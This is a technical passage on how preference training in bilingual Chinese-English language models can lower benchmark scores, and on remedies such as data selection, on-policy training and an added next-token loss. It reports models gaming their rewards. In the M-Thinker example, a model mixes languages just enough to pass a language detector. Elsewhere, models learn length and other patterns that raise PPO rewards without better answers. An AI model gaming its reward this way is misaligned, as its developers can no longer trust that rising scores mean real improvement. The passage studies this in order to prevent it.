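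A crude consistency reward can also fail to keep a model in the target language. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) examines M-Thinker, a training method that labels each whole response as either in the target language or not, and uses a stronger model as a judge to reward good reasoning. The trained model often produced reasoning full of Chinese and English words, with just enough of the target language to pass the detector. A reward based on a score for each sentence, or on the share of words in each language, would be harder to exploit. The team should also check the result with a different detector from the one used in training.

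Preference training on human judgments should have the opposite effect, provided that the annotators see answers to Chinese prompts and, like Zhipu's, mark answers down for needless language switching. A model can't learn much about when to stay in Chinese from English-only comparisons.

### Preference data in one language or several

Whether training in one language helps or harms another depends on how the two sets of gradients relate. The gradient of a loss is the direction in which a small change to the weights increases it fastest, and training moves the weights in the opposite direction. Let $g_P$ be the gradient of the loss on the preference data and $g_C$ the gradient of the model's loss on Chinese exam questions. After one small step of size $\eta$ on the preference data, the loss on the Chinese questions changes by approximately

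$$\Delta L_C \approx -\eta\; g_C \cdot g_P$$

The Chinese loss falls when its gradient and the preference gradient point in similar directions, because their dot product is then positive, and rises when they point in opposing directions. The same formula holds for English, so a gap can open between the languages whenever the preference gradient is more closely aligned with one language's gradient than with the other's. The formula does not imply that English data inherently raises the Chinese loss.

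*CONGRAD* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea on preference training in ten languages, including Chinese and English. Llama3-8B and Gemma2-2B wrote four answers to each prompt, graded them, and were then trained with DPO on the best and worst. One version used 1,000 prompts in a single language, and another used 100 prompts in each of the ten. After five rounds, the multilingual Gemma model won 59.5% of comparisons with its original version on average, while the single-language models won 38.1%. For Llama, the two approaches were almost equal, at 66.5% and 66.1%.

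Languages therefore helped one another at least in the smaller model, where the improvement came mainly from weaker languages such as Arabic and Korean. But they also interfered with one another somewhat. When the team kept only the half of the pairs whose gradients best matched a direction shared by all ten languages, Llama's win rate rose to 72.6%, compared with 66.3% for a random half. Part of this gain may come from discarding badly graded pairs, since the selected pairs overlapped more than chance would predict with those selected by the size of the difference in grades.

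After multilingual DPO without filtering, the average score on Global MMLU, a translated and partly rewritten version of MMLU, rose from 48.7 to 49.5 for Llama and from 38.9 to 40.5 for Gemma. That is reassuring about the method in general but not about Chinese, because the average covers ten languages and gains in the others could offset a large fall in Chinese. If the other nine languages had gained 1.5 points each, Llama's average would have risen by 0.8 even if its Chinese score had fallen by 5.5.

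In *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained five models jointly across languages with DPO. They tested the models on MMMLU, a human translation of MMLU into 14 languages, including Chinese, and reported English separately from the average of the other languages. English accuracy rose by 1.8 to 8.0 points, and the average for the other languages rose by 2.5 to 13.9 points. In every model, that average rose at least as much as English accuracy.

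The data were annotated answers to benchmark-style questions, so the training targeted accuracy directly and this is not a test of ordinary preference training. The other languages also started lower and had more room to improve. But the result shows that DPO does not inherently favor English. MMMLU is the kind of benchmark with matching questions that a bilingual team should use.

Small amounts of preference data in a language can also have a large effect. In *Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment*, Lin, Son and colleagues (2026) first trained models on preferences in several languages, using a method designed to make later adaptation quick. With 100 preference pairs in a new language, win rates were up to 33.4% higher than with standard methods. This suggests that a Chinese-English model's answers could improve in both languages without equal numbers of preference pairs.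 Whether so few pairs would also protect knowledge is a separate question.

### Possible causes of a gap

Four explanations for a language gap are plausible, and they predict different patterns of results.

| Possible cause | What a team would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Too little Chinese in the training data | The gap shrinks when the team translates some of the same pairs into Chinese |
| Loss of knowledge about China | CMMLU falls mostly in its China-specific subjects, with little or no gap on translated MMLU |
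| Refusals | Written scores fall more than letter-probability scores, mainly in politics and modern history |
| A reward model that is worse at Chinese | The reward model agrees less often with annotators on Chinese comparisons that it has not seen |

The share of Chinese in the preference data could explain why MiniCPM showed a gap between Chinese and English losses while CT-LLM, which trained mostly on Chinese pairs, did not. But MiniCPM also had a much higher learning rate, and Qwen1.5-7B improved in Chinese mathematics after training on English pairs. Most likely, English-heavy data fail to protect Chinese knowledge, and large weight changes then degrade it.

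The balance of languages in pretraining is a weaker explanation. About 73% of the text in InternLM2's pretraining data, by size, was English and 27% Chinese, yet the 7B base model scored almost the same on MMLU, CMMLU and C-Eval. Training on English may still weaken a model's Chinese somewhat. *Curse of bilinguality* (Zhou and Matusevych, 2025) compared four Chinese-only models with four bilingual ones on 55 Chinese language tasks. The Chinese-only models were consistently better on 12 tasks and worse on 4. These results concern pretraining, though, and a model that starts preference training with weaker Chinese will not necessarily lose more of it.

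A loss of knowledge about China could also produce a gap, since this knowledge can vary separately from general ability. On the Chinese culture questions in Chinese SimpleQA, ByteDance's Doubao-pro-32k had an F-score of 61.8, compared with 45.7 for OpenAI's o1-preview, although o1-preview did better overall. For such a loss to explain MiniCPM's whole gap, its score on the 16 China-specific CMMLU subjects would have had to fall by almost ten points more than its score on the other 51. Such a loss can't explain the gaps on MathBench.

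Refusals probably had little to do with MiniCPM's loss, since there is no obvious reason why training on general English preference data would make a model start refusing Chinese exam questions. They are more likely to explain losses in commercial models with extensive safety training. If a model that scores 70% on C-Eval starts refusing a quarter of the questions in 4 of the 52 subjects, its overall score falls by about 1.3 points, even though it has lost no knowledge. That drop is larger than most of the published losses.

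Reward models may well be less accurate on Chinese than on English. Li and colleagues cite earlier work that found large differences between languages in reward models, and they had their own models grade every language with an English prompt because those models followed English instructions best. If a reward model picks the right answer with probability $p$, its right choices outnumber its wrong ones by $2p-1$ of all pairs. With 75% accuracy on English and 65% on Chinese, that margin would be 50% of pairs for English and 30% for Chinese. Chinese would then get 40% less useful signal from the same number of comparisons, along with more random changes to the model. This could matter for PPO but not directly for MiniCPM or Qwen1.5, because DPO uses no separate reward model.

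An experiment on a small model could separate the first two explanations using fairly little compute. The team would train copies of one SFT checkpoint on the same preference pairs in English, in Chinese translation, and half in each language, each at a high and a low learning rate. Testing all six models on translated MMLU and on CMMLU by subject would show whether the gap depends on the language of the data, the size of the weight changes or the content of the questions.

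## Choosing preference data, rewards and the order of training stages

Preference training protects an ability only if the data include tasks that require it and the reward is reliably higher for good answers than for bad ones. Reward models trained on human comparisons often fail to score answers this way on facts and mathematics, which the four benchmarks test. The order of stages also matters. In one experiment, fine-tuning on code after reinforcement learning on mathematics cut a model's score on competition problems from 73% to 42%.

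### What reward models miss

Hou and colleagues tested ChatGLM's reward models on pairs of answers with carefully checked human labels. The 32B reward model matched the labels on 65% of the pairs and the 6B one on 59%, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy on the training pairs was only 68% and 64%, so overfitting explains little of the error. A score of 100% is not a realistic target, since InstructGPT's annotators agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

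An average accuracy of 65% can hide large differences between tasks. A reward model that is right on 80% of writing pairs and 50% of mathematics pairs would score 65% on an equal mix of the two. The ChatGLM team published no accuracy by task. It inferred that its reward model was weak in mathematics and logic by looking at which abilities improved during training. It also reported, from experience, that the reward model had trouble finding errors in code.

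Zheng, Dou and colleagues at Fudan University and ByteDance (2023) provide more direct evidence in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*. They trained a 7B reward model on 30,000 Chinese pairs, then read several test pairs on which it disagreed most with people. In each pair, the answer the model scored higher was notably longer and contained some invented facts. One prompt asked who Zou Kai is. The better answer correctly described a gymnast born in Sichuan in 1988 who became an Olympic champion. The worse answer gave a different birthplace and birth year and listed more competitions, and the model scored it much higher.

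Their English reward model had a related fault. It gave low scores to answers that admitted a lack of information and high scores to confident but wrong answers. The team picked these cases because they were extreme, so the examples show how a reward model can fail but not how often it does.

The Chinese reward model was more accurate overall than the English one, which the team attributes to the two answers in a Chinese test pair usually differing more in quality. High accuracy may therefore just mean that the pairs were easy. It also doesn't guarantee good results from PPO. The reward models were about as accurate after 200 steps as after all 1,000, yet PPO with a 200-step reward model gave unsatisfactory results.

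### How a flawed reward lowers accuracy

Suppose an SFT model, asked about an athlete, gives a short correct answer 70% of the time and a long invented one 30% of the time. The reward model scores the long answer 0.5 higher. PPO samples both kinds and makes the long ones a little more probable at each step because their reward is above average. The KL penalty limits this shift but does not reverse it. The odds of a long answer are multiplied by $e^{0.5/\beta}$ in the best possible model under a KL penalty with weight $\beta$.

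With $\beta = 0.5$, that factor is 2.7, so the share of invented answers rises from 30% to 54% and accuracy falls from 70% to 46%. With $\beta = 0.1$, 98% of the answers are invented. InternLM2's developers set $\beta$ to only 0.01, but real runs stop long before they reach this optimum, so the outcome depends on the number of training steps as well as the penalty.

The same formula gives a simple approximation for any question on which the reward changes the model only slightly:

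$$\Delta A \approx \frac{p(1-p)}{\beta}\,\big(\bar r_{\text{right}} - \bar r_{\text{wrong}}\big)$$

Here $\Delta A$ is the change in accuracy, $p$ is the share of the SFT model's answers that are right, and $\bar r_{\text{right}}$ and $\bar r_{\text{wrong}}$ are the average rewards of its right and wrong answers. If 60% of the answers are right, wrong answers score 0.1 higher on average, and $\beta$ is 0.5, accuracy falls by about 4.8 points. A reward model that cannot recognize correct answers lowers accuracy only when wrong answers tend to have something else it rewards, such as length or confidence.

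A team can measure this gap before starting PPO. It samples perhaps twenty answers from the SFT model to each of several hundred questions with known answers, scores them with the reward model, and compares the average scores of right and wrong answers to the same question. It should make this comparison separately for each language and subject, because a negative gap on, say, Chinese history questions predicts a loss that the reward model's overall accuracy would not show.

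The reward does not reliably show when training is going wrong. In ordinary PPO runs, Zheng and colleagues saw it rise while neither people nor GPT-4 judged the answers to be better. The model had learned patterns that earned high scores. Its answers became longer, and their perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the text is to the model, fell. The team recommends monitoring answer length, perplexity and the KL divergence from the SFT model. None of these measures knowledge, but a sudden change in any of them is a good reason to stop training and run the benchmarks.

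### Prompts, corrective pairs and answer keys

The obvious way to protect mathematics, factual knowledge and output formats is to include prompts for all of them, in both Chinese and English. Zhipu sorted ChatGLM's prompts by the user's intention and made sure each category had enough. A classifier removed prompts that were unclear or unanswerable, such as a request for tomorrow's winning lottery number. The model then wrote several answers to each remaining prompt, and the team dropped the prompt if the reward model gave all the answers similar scores.

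The last filter saves computing, because PPO learns little from answers with equal rewards. But it can undo the effort to cover mathematics. If the reward model can't distinguish right solutions from wrong ones, it may give them similar scores, and the filter will remove the questions where feedback would help the language model most. A team should count how many prompts of each kind remain after filtering in each language. For questions with known answers, the team can instead keep those that the language model answers correctly only some of the time.

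Another remedy is to have the reward model apply different standards to different tasks. Meta used separate reward models for helpfulness and safety in Llama 2. InternLM2's developers instead trained a single conditional reward model on up to 2.4 million preference pairs, covering dialogue, poetry, code, mathematics, formatted output and other areas. It scores each answer using a system prompt for that kind of task, which the chat model is not given. It can therefore reward correct steps in a proof and style in a poem without averaging the two standards.

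They also changed the reward model's loss to concentrate on difficult pairs. Let $P$ be the probability that the reward model assigns to the human choice. The usual loss, $-\log P$, gets an extra weight:

$$w(P) = \big(1 - 2\max(0,\,P - \tfrac12)\big)^2$$

A pair the reward model ranks correctly with 90% confidence has a weight of 0.04, while any pair it ranks wrongly keeps its full weight of 1.

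This may help explain why the team could repair a fault with very few examples. After each round of PPO, it looked for exploits, meaning patterns that earned high rewards without improving the answers. It then used answers from early and late PPO checkpoints to build preference pairs that demonstrated the exploit. Adding 20 to 100 such pairs largely stopped it. In a slower process, annotators compared answers from the SFT model and several PPO checkpoints, so that the reward model was also trained on the high-scoring answers it would have to evaluate next.

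A patch for the fault in the Fudan example would be a set of pairs that rank a short, correct biography above a long, invented one. Writing some pairs in each language would be sensible, because a correction in English might not carry over to Chinese. InternLM2's exam scores hardly changed during PPO, but that result reflects the whole recipe, so we can't tell from it how much the reward design contributed.

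For questions with a single correct answer, a team doesn't need a reward model, because a program can compare the final answer with a key and return 1 or 0. A parser can also check whether JSON is valid, which would have caught a fault that appeared in ChatGLM after RLHF. These rewards don't depend on style, but a right answer reached by bad reasoning can still receive one.

In a bilingual model, the checker has to work equally well in both languages. If it fails to recognize correct answers written in Chinese, training will push the model to finish Chinese answers in English. Training on exam-style questions also makes the exams less useful for detecting losses, because the model gets better at the format. At least one exam in each language should therefore have no counterpart in the training data.

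### Selecting preference pairs

Some preference pairs cause more forgetting than others. In *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026) present BALIGN, a method that rates each pair by three features and keeps the pairs with the lowest combined risk.

The first feature is the reference margin, which is the average log-probability per token that the starting model gives the preferred answer, minus the same average for the rejected one. A large margin in either direction counts as risky. When it is strongly negative, training has to reverse a strong preference for the rejected answer, and when it is strongly positive, the model already ranks the pair correctly and has little to learn. DPO still changes the model in the second case because its loss measures only movement away from the starting model. Every pair therefore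 starts with the same loss of 0.69.

The second feature is the difference in length between the two answers, which can dominate the update when it is large. The third is how much vocabulary the pair shares with a set of general benchmark questions, measured by TF-IDF, which gives more weight to words that are rare in other texts.

The team divided an English preference dataset into fifths by each feature and trained a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each fifth. Scores on five benchmarks fell by an average of 0.08 points after training on the fifth with the smallest margins and 3.48 points after training on the fifth with the largest. The drops were 0.38 points for the fifth with the smallest length differences and 2.19 for the fifth with the largest. Vocabulary overlap didn't predict forgetting, but the model learned less about human preferences from pairs with more overlap.

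The main experiment used DPO on either the helpfulness or the harmlessness part of the dataset, each with more than 42,000 pairs. Every selection method could keep 5% of the pairs. Each cell below gives the MMLU score, then the GSM8K score.

| Model and data | Before | All pairs | Random 5% | BALIGN's 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, helpfulness | 68.78 / 84.91 | 66.22 / 76.27 | 68.22 / 83.17 | 68.46 / 85.60 |
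| Llama-3.1-8B, harmlessness | 68.78 / 84.91 | 65.66 / 76.57 | 67.72 / 82.79 | 67.97 / 84.61 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, helpfulness | 73.49 / 84.08 | 73.02 / 83.85 | 73.37 / 84.00 | 72.89 / 84.69 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, harmlessness | 73.49 / 84.08 | 73.00 / 80.74 | 73.16 / 82.34 | 73.05 / 83.85 |

Training Llama on all the helpfulness pairs lowered its GSM8K score by 8.6 points, but training on a random 5% lowered it by only 1.7. Most of the benefit therefore came from training for about 50 update steps instead of about 1,000. BALIGN's selection raised GSM8K by a further 1.6 points over the random pairs, on average across the four rows, and made no difference on MMLU. The largest gain, 2.4 points, is a little over two standard errors.

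The selected pairs also taught the preferences better. On new pairs, Llama gave a higher probability to the preferred answer 66.3% of the time after training on BALIGN's helpfulness pairs, compared with 64.8% after training on random pairs and 65.4% after training on the full set. This measure does not show whether users would like Llama's answers more.

A team with a large preference dataset should probably try a small random sample first, since this takes almost no effort. If it then wants to select pairs by these features, it should do so separately in each language, because a Chinese pair shares few words with English benchmark questions and would get a low risk score for vocabulary whatever its content. Kim and colleagues tested only English. Both starting models had already been through preference training, so the losses come from an additional round.

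### Training on the model's own answers

PPO is on-policy, meaning it trains on answers written by the current model, whereas SFT trains the model to imitate fixed answers. Two studies found that on-policy training causes far less forgetting, even when the model learns the new task just as well.

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) trained models on one task at a time: following instructions (IFEval), answering MMLU questions, or reaching a target number by arithmetic (Countdown). They tested each model on the other tasks, along with MATH and two safety tests. For SFT, they used correct answers generated by a 70B Llama model. For reinforcement learning, they used GRPO, a relative of PPO that samples several answers to each prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Each cell gives the change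 in points on the trained task, then the average change on the others.

| Model | Method | IFEval | MMLU | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | SFT | +25.2, −27.8 | +11.1, −38.5 | +25.5, −36.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GRPO | +18.4, −3.4 | +14.6, +0.2 | +60.4, +0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | SFT | +24.2, −5.6 | +9.4, −14.6 | +10.4, −29.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GRPO | +17.0, −0.2 | +8.4, −0.2 | +29.2, +0.3 |

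The SFT losses are much larger than an ordinary SFT stage would cause, because the data covered a single narrow task. After SFT on Countdown, Llama's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general conversation, fell from 41.6% to zero, while after GRPO on the same task it was 42.0%. The SFT model may still know a good deal, but it no longer answers ordinary requests properly.

The difference in forgetting depended mostly on where the answers came from. SFT on correct answers that the model had written once, before training, still caused severe forgetting. But when Qwen models wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the data, SFT reached similar or better accuracy on the trained task with little or no forgetting. The KL penalty was not the main reason, since GRPO caused about as little forgetting without it, except when Llama was trained on IFEval. A simpler reinforcement learning method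 that does not compare answers within a group also caused little forgetting, though the model learned less.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue in *RL's Razor* that many different models can solve a new task equally well, and that on-policy training tends to find one close to the starting model. Suppose a model answers a question correctly and briefly 30% of the time, correctly at length 10% of the time, and wrongly the other 60%. Rewarding its correct answers leads towards 75% brief and 25% long answers, which keeps their original ratio. Training it on the answers of a teacher who always answers at length would lead towards 100% long answers. Both resulting models would always be right, but the KL divergence from the starting model is 0.92 in the first case and 2.30 in the second.

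The team trained dozens of versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions or tool use, and measured forgetting on six general benchmarks, including MMLU. The KL divergence between the starting and trained models on the new task explained 71% of the variation in forgetting. It explained 96% in a small image-recognition network, where the team could run hundreds of experiments. In that network, SFT on labels chosen to keep the network as close as possible to its starting point caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

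Chen and colleagues found a weaker correlation, 0.52, between KL divergence and losses on other tasks. In one case, a 1B Llama model trained on its own initial answers to MMLU questions had a smaller KL divergence than one trained on the 70B model's answers (39.3 versus 48.4) but lost more on other tasks (34.6 points versus 28.9). The correlation may understate the relationship within each task because it pools three tasks, and for any given model and method, the divergence on Countdown was at least 15 times as large as on the other two. Even so, KL divergence is better used as a warning sign than as a substitute for benchmarks.

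Shenfeld and colleagues also tried SimPO, a relative of DPO, with fixed correct and incorrect answers from other models. It caused about as much forgetting as SFT. DPO on a fixed dataset may therefore lack much of PPO's protection against forgetting. A team can recover some of that protection by generating new answers with the current model before each round of DPO and forming preference pairs from them.

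The evidence from bilingual models is mixed. InternLM2's benchmark scores fell more during SFT than during PPO, at least under one interpretation of its starting point, but its PPO also included a next-token loss. After DPO on the same fixed English dataset, MiniCPM scored lower on Chinese exams, while Qwen1.5-7B showed no visible harm.

Neither study used human preferences as the reward or tested Chinese. The reinforcement learning runs used language models of at most 8 billion parameters. In the small-network experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues, every correct label was equally good, whereas a learned reward contains errors. On-policy training may keep a model close to its starting point at first, but it will eventually move the model toward answers that the reward wrongly scores highly, as happened in the Fudan team's PPO runs.

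### One mixed stage or several in sequence

A later training stage can undo the gains from an earlier one. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on competition mathematics with GRPO, which raised its MATH500 score from 56.6% to 73.0%. They then fine-tuned it on 25,000 coding examples. Its score on a programming test rose from 57.1% to 62.5%, but its MATH500 score fell to 42.3%, well below the original 56.6%. They fine-tuned only a small set of added weights, because training all the weights had also caused a substantial drop.

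Their remedy is to change the earlier stage so that its results survive later training. The method, FRPO, optimizes the worst average reward that any model within a certain KL distance could have. For each prompt, this leads to the objective

$$-\lambda \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\lambda}\big] \;\approx\; \mathbb{E}[r] - \frac{\operatorname{Var}(r)}{2\lambda}$$

where $r$ is the reward of an answer, $\mathbb{E}$ and $\operatorname{Var}$ are the mean and variance over the model's answers to that prompt, and $\lambda$ sets how much the method penalizes variation. A model that always solves one problem and never solves another has the same average reward as one that solves both half the time, but it scores better on this objective. With $\lambda = 2$, the values are 0.50 and 0.44.

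With that setting, the model again reached 73.0% on MATH500 and fell only to 64.5% after the same coding stage, while its programming score rose just as much. Other values of $\lambda$ gave between 44.5% and 63.1%, with no steady pattern, so the exact benefit is uncertain. But the 22-point advantage over GRPO is far larger than the two- or three-point variation between repeated fine-tuning runs.

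Teams should avoid a narrow SFT stage after preference training. If they have to add a new skill late, they should include examples of the older skills in the same stage. Broader stages have smaller effects, such as the 1.9 points that Qwen3-32B lost in mathematics during its third stage. A safety stage need not lower scores much either. When Sabbaghi and colleagues trained a Mistral model with GRPO on harmful and harmless prompts, its MMLU score went from 55.0 to 54.9 and its GSM8K score from 50.5 to 48.4. The GSM8K drop is about one and a half standard errors.

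The alternative is a single stage in which each batch mixes mathematics, code, knowledge questions and ordinary conversation, so that the model trains on all of them throughout. DeepSeek trained V3.2 this way, combining reasoning, agent tasks and human preferences in one GRPO stage to avoid forgetting between stages.

Mixing tasks in training creates a problem when their rewards differ in scale. In Sabbaghi and colleagues' experiments, rewards had a standard deviation of about 0.5 in mathematics and 0.05 in safety training. If a team mixed the two without rescaling, a typical mathematics answer would affect the weights about ten times as much as a typical safety answer. Dividing each reward by the standard deviation for its kind of task would be a simple correction. The same problem can arise between languages if a reward model's scores vary more in English than in Chinese.

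### Distilling earlier checkpoints into the final model

Distillation means training one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. It lets a team train specialists separately, each in the way that suits its task, and combine their abilities afterwards. For V3.2, DeepSeek used specialists to generate training data before the mixed stage. Zhipu trained GLM-5 in successive stages of reinforcement learning for reasoning, agent tasks and general quality, and distilled from earlier stages to recover abilities that later ones had weakened. For MiMo-V2-Flash, Xiaomi distilled several specialist teachers into one student.

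The simplest form of distillation is SFT on the teacher's answers. Results on forgetting suggest this is safer when the teacher is a specialist trained with reinforcement learning from the same checkpoint as the student, because its answers are still close to what the student would write. Chen and colleagues found that SFT on answers a model had produced during GRPO taught the task almost as well as GRPO and caused only slightly more forgetting.

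GLM-5 and MiMo-V2-Flash used on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the answer and the teacher assesses each token. The reward for a token is

$$\log \pi_{\text{teacher}} - \log \pi_{\text{student}}$$

where the two probabilities are those that the models give that token at that point in the text. If the teacher gives it 80% and the student 20%, the reward is +1.39. With the probabilities reversed, it is −1.39. This gives the student feedback on every token, whereas an answer key gives one mark for a whole solution.

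Distillation can restore only abilities that the teacher still has, and only on the kinds of prompts the team includes. Distilling from a mathematics specialist on English questions may do little for the student's mathematics in Chinese. For Chinese factual knowledge, the best teacher may be the SFT model from just before preference training. The student would answer Chinese knowledge questions, and the SFT model would score the tokens in those answers. This has the same effect as extending the KL penalty to those questions.

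## Adding a next-token loss during preference training

A simpler way to protect an ability is to keep training on text that uses it. While preference training makes highly rated answers more probable, an added next-token loss keeps the model good at predicting fixed text, such as pages from the pretraining data. When Zheng and colleagues tried this on a 7B Chinese model, its C-Eval score fell less than it did without the added loss. Qwen, InternLM2 and ChatGLM were all trained with some version of the method, but their developers disagree about how much text it takes, and none published scores from a run without it.

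### The PPO-ptx objective

PPO with an added next-token loss on pretraining text goes by the name PPO-ptx. Training maximizes

$$J(\theta) = J_{\text{PPO}}(\theta) + \gamma\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}_{\text{text}}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(z)\big]$$

Here $z$ is a passage from the collection of fixed text, $\mathcal{D}_{\text{text}}$, and $\log\pi_\theta(z)$ is the negative of the pretraining loss, summed over the passage's tokens. The coefficient $\gamma$ weights this term, and $\gamma = 0$ gives plain PPO.

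Many programs average the log-probabilities of the tokens instead of summing them. Suppose a passage has four tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.9. The average log-probability is −0.83. If an update halves the probability of the third token, the average drops to −1.00. With $\gamma = 0.5$, this lowers the objective by 0.09, so the update improves the objective overall only if the PPO term rises by more than that.

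The PPO term is

$$J_{\text{PPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\min\big(\rho A,\; \operatorname{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big)\Big]$$

where the average runs over the tokens of the model's own answers. The ratio $\rho$ is the token's probability now, divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. The advantage $A$ measures how much better the answer turned out than a second network, the value model, had predicted at that point. The rewards behind $A$ already include the KL penalty. The clip function holds $\rho$ between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$, which removes the incentive for large jumps. With $\epsilon = 0.2$ and a positive advantage, a token that had a probability of 0.10 stops earning anything extra once it reaches 0.12. The text term has no such limit, so only $\gamma$ and the learning rate control how hard it pulls.

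### One training step

A step of PPO-ptx, with the batch sizes that Zheng and colleagues used for their PPO experiments, goes like this:

1. The program draws 128 prompts, and the model writes an answer to each.
2. The reward model scores the answers, and the program subtracts the KL penalty.
3. The program combines these rewards with the value model's predictions to get an advantage for every token.
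4. The program takes 32 of the answers and also draws some passages of fixed text. The model assigns a probability to every token in both.
5. The program computes the gradient of the PPO term on the answers and of the next-token term on the passages, multiplies the second by $\gamma$, adds the two and updates the weights.
6. It repeats the last two operations with the other answers and fresh passages, which makes four updates in all.

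The next-token loss adds little training time because its fixed text needs no sampling, reward or value estimate. Hou and colleagues report that generating the answers generally takes more than 80% of PPO's training time, so passages with as many tokens as the answers would lengthen a step by a fifth at most. The text does take up memory, though, and long passages may require smaller batches.

### What the KL penalty misses

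The KL penalty covers only the model's own answers to the training prompts. Even there, it is lenient when the model drops a kind of answer that was already uncommon. Suppose the SFT model answers a certain request in JSON 10% of the time and in prose 90% of the time, and PPO cuts the share of JSON to 0.1%. The KL divergence for that prompt is

$$0.999\log\frac{0.999}{0.9} + 0.001\log\frac{0.001}{0.1} \approx 0.10$$

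With a KL coefficient of 0.04, this lowers the model's reward by 0.004 on average. Losing the JSON answers completely would lower it hardly any further, because the KL penalty is averaged over what the model now writes, and it now almost never writes JSON. The next-token loss on a stored JSON answer, by contrast, would rise by $\log 100$, or 4.6, because it depends only on the probability of that answer.

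For exam knowledge the bigger problem is that the training prompts don't ask about it. The approximation for how one update changes the loss on Chinese exam questions now gets another term:

$$\Delta L_C \approx -\eta\,\big(g_C\cdot g_P + \gamma\; g_C\cdot g_T\big)$$

As before, $\eta$ is the step size, $g_C$ is the gradient of the loss on the exam questions and $g_P$ is the gradient of the preference loss. $g_T$ is the gradient of the next-token loss on the fixed text. If $g_C\cdot g_P$ is −0.02, preference training harms the exam answers. If $g_C\cdot g_T$ is 0.05, a coefficient of 0.4 on the next-token loss just cancels the harm. With less relevant text, for which $g_C\cdot g_T$ is only 0.005, the coefficient would have to be 4, at which point the text would probably dominate training. The choice of text can therefore matter as much as the coefficient.

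The added loss on pretraining text can also restore abilities that SFT weakened. At the end of pretraining, the average gradient on that text is close to zero, because the model has learned about as much from it as its training allows. SFT then moves the weights, and the gradient now points partly back towards the base model. A model may therefore finish PPO-ptx with a higher exam score than the SFT model had, but the added loss can also undo some of the intended effects of SFT. A KL penalty on the same passages would instead keep the model's predictions close to those of the SFT model, including its faults.

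### The Fudan test on C-Eval

Zheng and colleagues started from OpenChineseLLaMA, a version of Meta's LLaMA-7B further pretrained on Chinese text. They fine-tuned it for two passes on a million instructions and then trained it with PPO. Their PPO experiments used 20,000 prompts that tested helpfulness and 8,000 that tested harmlessness. They compared the SFT model, a PPO model and a PPO-ptx model, which adds the next-token loss, on C-Eval with worked examples in the prompt. The score fell after PPO, but it fell less with the added loss.

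This is direct evidence for the remedy on one of the four benchmarks, but it is unclear how the two models differed. The PPO model in the comparison is PPO-max, the team's own tuned version of PPO, and the team lists a pretraining loss among its components, added to reduce the alignment tax. If both models had this loss, they must have differed in some other way, perhaps in its coefficient. More likely, the PPO-max model in this comparison was trained without it, because the team credits the smaller decline to the pretraining data. Either way, the direction of the result is more reliable than its size.

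The model was also an unusual choice for testing lost Chinese knowledge. Bai and colleagues list a C-Eval score of 27.3 for the original LLaMA-7B, where guessing gives 25, so nearly all the knowledge C-Eval could detect must have come from the later Chinese pretraining or from SFT. The choice of text for the added loss therefore matters a great deal. Passages from LLaMA's original, mostly English data would do little to protect what the model had learned about Chinese law or history. The paper doesn't specify which text was used.

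The team also trained an English model with PPO but tested only the Chinese model on a knowledge benchmark, so this experiment provides no measure of the gap between the two languages. They acknowledge leaving many available benchmarks unused.

Another of their observations helps explain why the KL penalty was not enough. In a run with a KL coefficient of 0.05, the answers improved a good deal while the divergence from the SFT model stayed near zero. PPO-max also has a KL penalty, but it still lost points on C-Eval. The results may come from different runs, but together they suggest that a model can stay very close to its SFT version on the training prompts and still get worse at exam questions.

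### How much text Qwen and InternLM2 used

The industrial recipes differ in both the kind of text and the amount.

| Model | Fixed text | Coefficient | Amount of text | KL coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Pretraining data | Not published | Much more than the PPO data | 0.04 |
| InternLM2 | Pretraining data | 0.5 | About half as much as the PPO data | 0.01 |
| ChatGLM | Human-written answers for particular tasks | Not published | A small amount | Not published |

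Bai and colleagues found that the KL penalty alone prevented the alignment tax on benchmarks not strictly about code or mathematics, such as tests of commonsense knowledge and reading comprehension. They limit this claim to the reward model they used and do not say whether it holds for exams such as C-Eval. Their finding suggests that, of the four benchmarks, GSM8K most clearly needs the added loss, and that a team with limited compute could start with worked solutions and code.

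They also say that the added loss works only with much more pretraining data than PPO data. InternLM2's developers used about half as much pretraining data as PPO data, and the model's exam scores barely changed during PPO. These two pieces of advice can't both be general rules, but they may conflict less than they appear to.

The weight of the next-token loss depends on whether the program sums or averages it over the text tokens. If it sums, doubling the text has the same effect as doubling the coefficient. InternLM2's coefficient of 0.5, with half as much text as PPO data, would give a total weight of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A team with ten times as much text as PPO data would reach the same total with a coefficient of 0.025. If the program averages, adding text does not change the weight, but it makes the gradient less noisy and covers more subjects. Going from half as much text as PPO data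 to ten times as much would then cut the noise by a factor of about 4.5, the square root of 20. Neither team says whether or how it averages the loss.

The coefficients are hard to compare because the rewards are on different scales. Qwen's developers normalized rewards using a running mean. InternLM2's developers used a penalty to keep reward scores between −5 and 5, and they did not rescale the advantages. If InternLM2's advantages typically had twice the spread of another team's, its PPO gradient would be about twice as large, and a coefficient of 0.5 would restrain the model only about as much as 0.25 would for the other team. For the same reason, Qwen's KL penalty was not necessarily four times as strong as InternLM2's, even though its coefficient was 0.04 and InternLM2's was 0.01.

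The reward models could also explain part of the disagreement. InternLM2's reward model was trained on preference pairs that included mathematics and code, so PPO itself may have trained those abilities and left less decline for the next-token loss to prevent.

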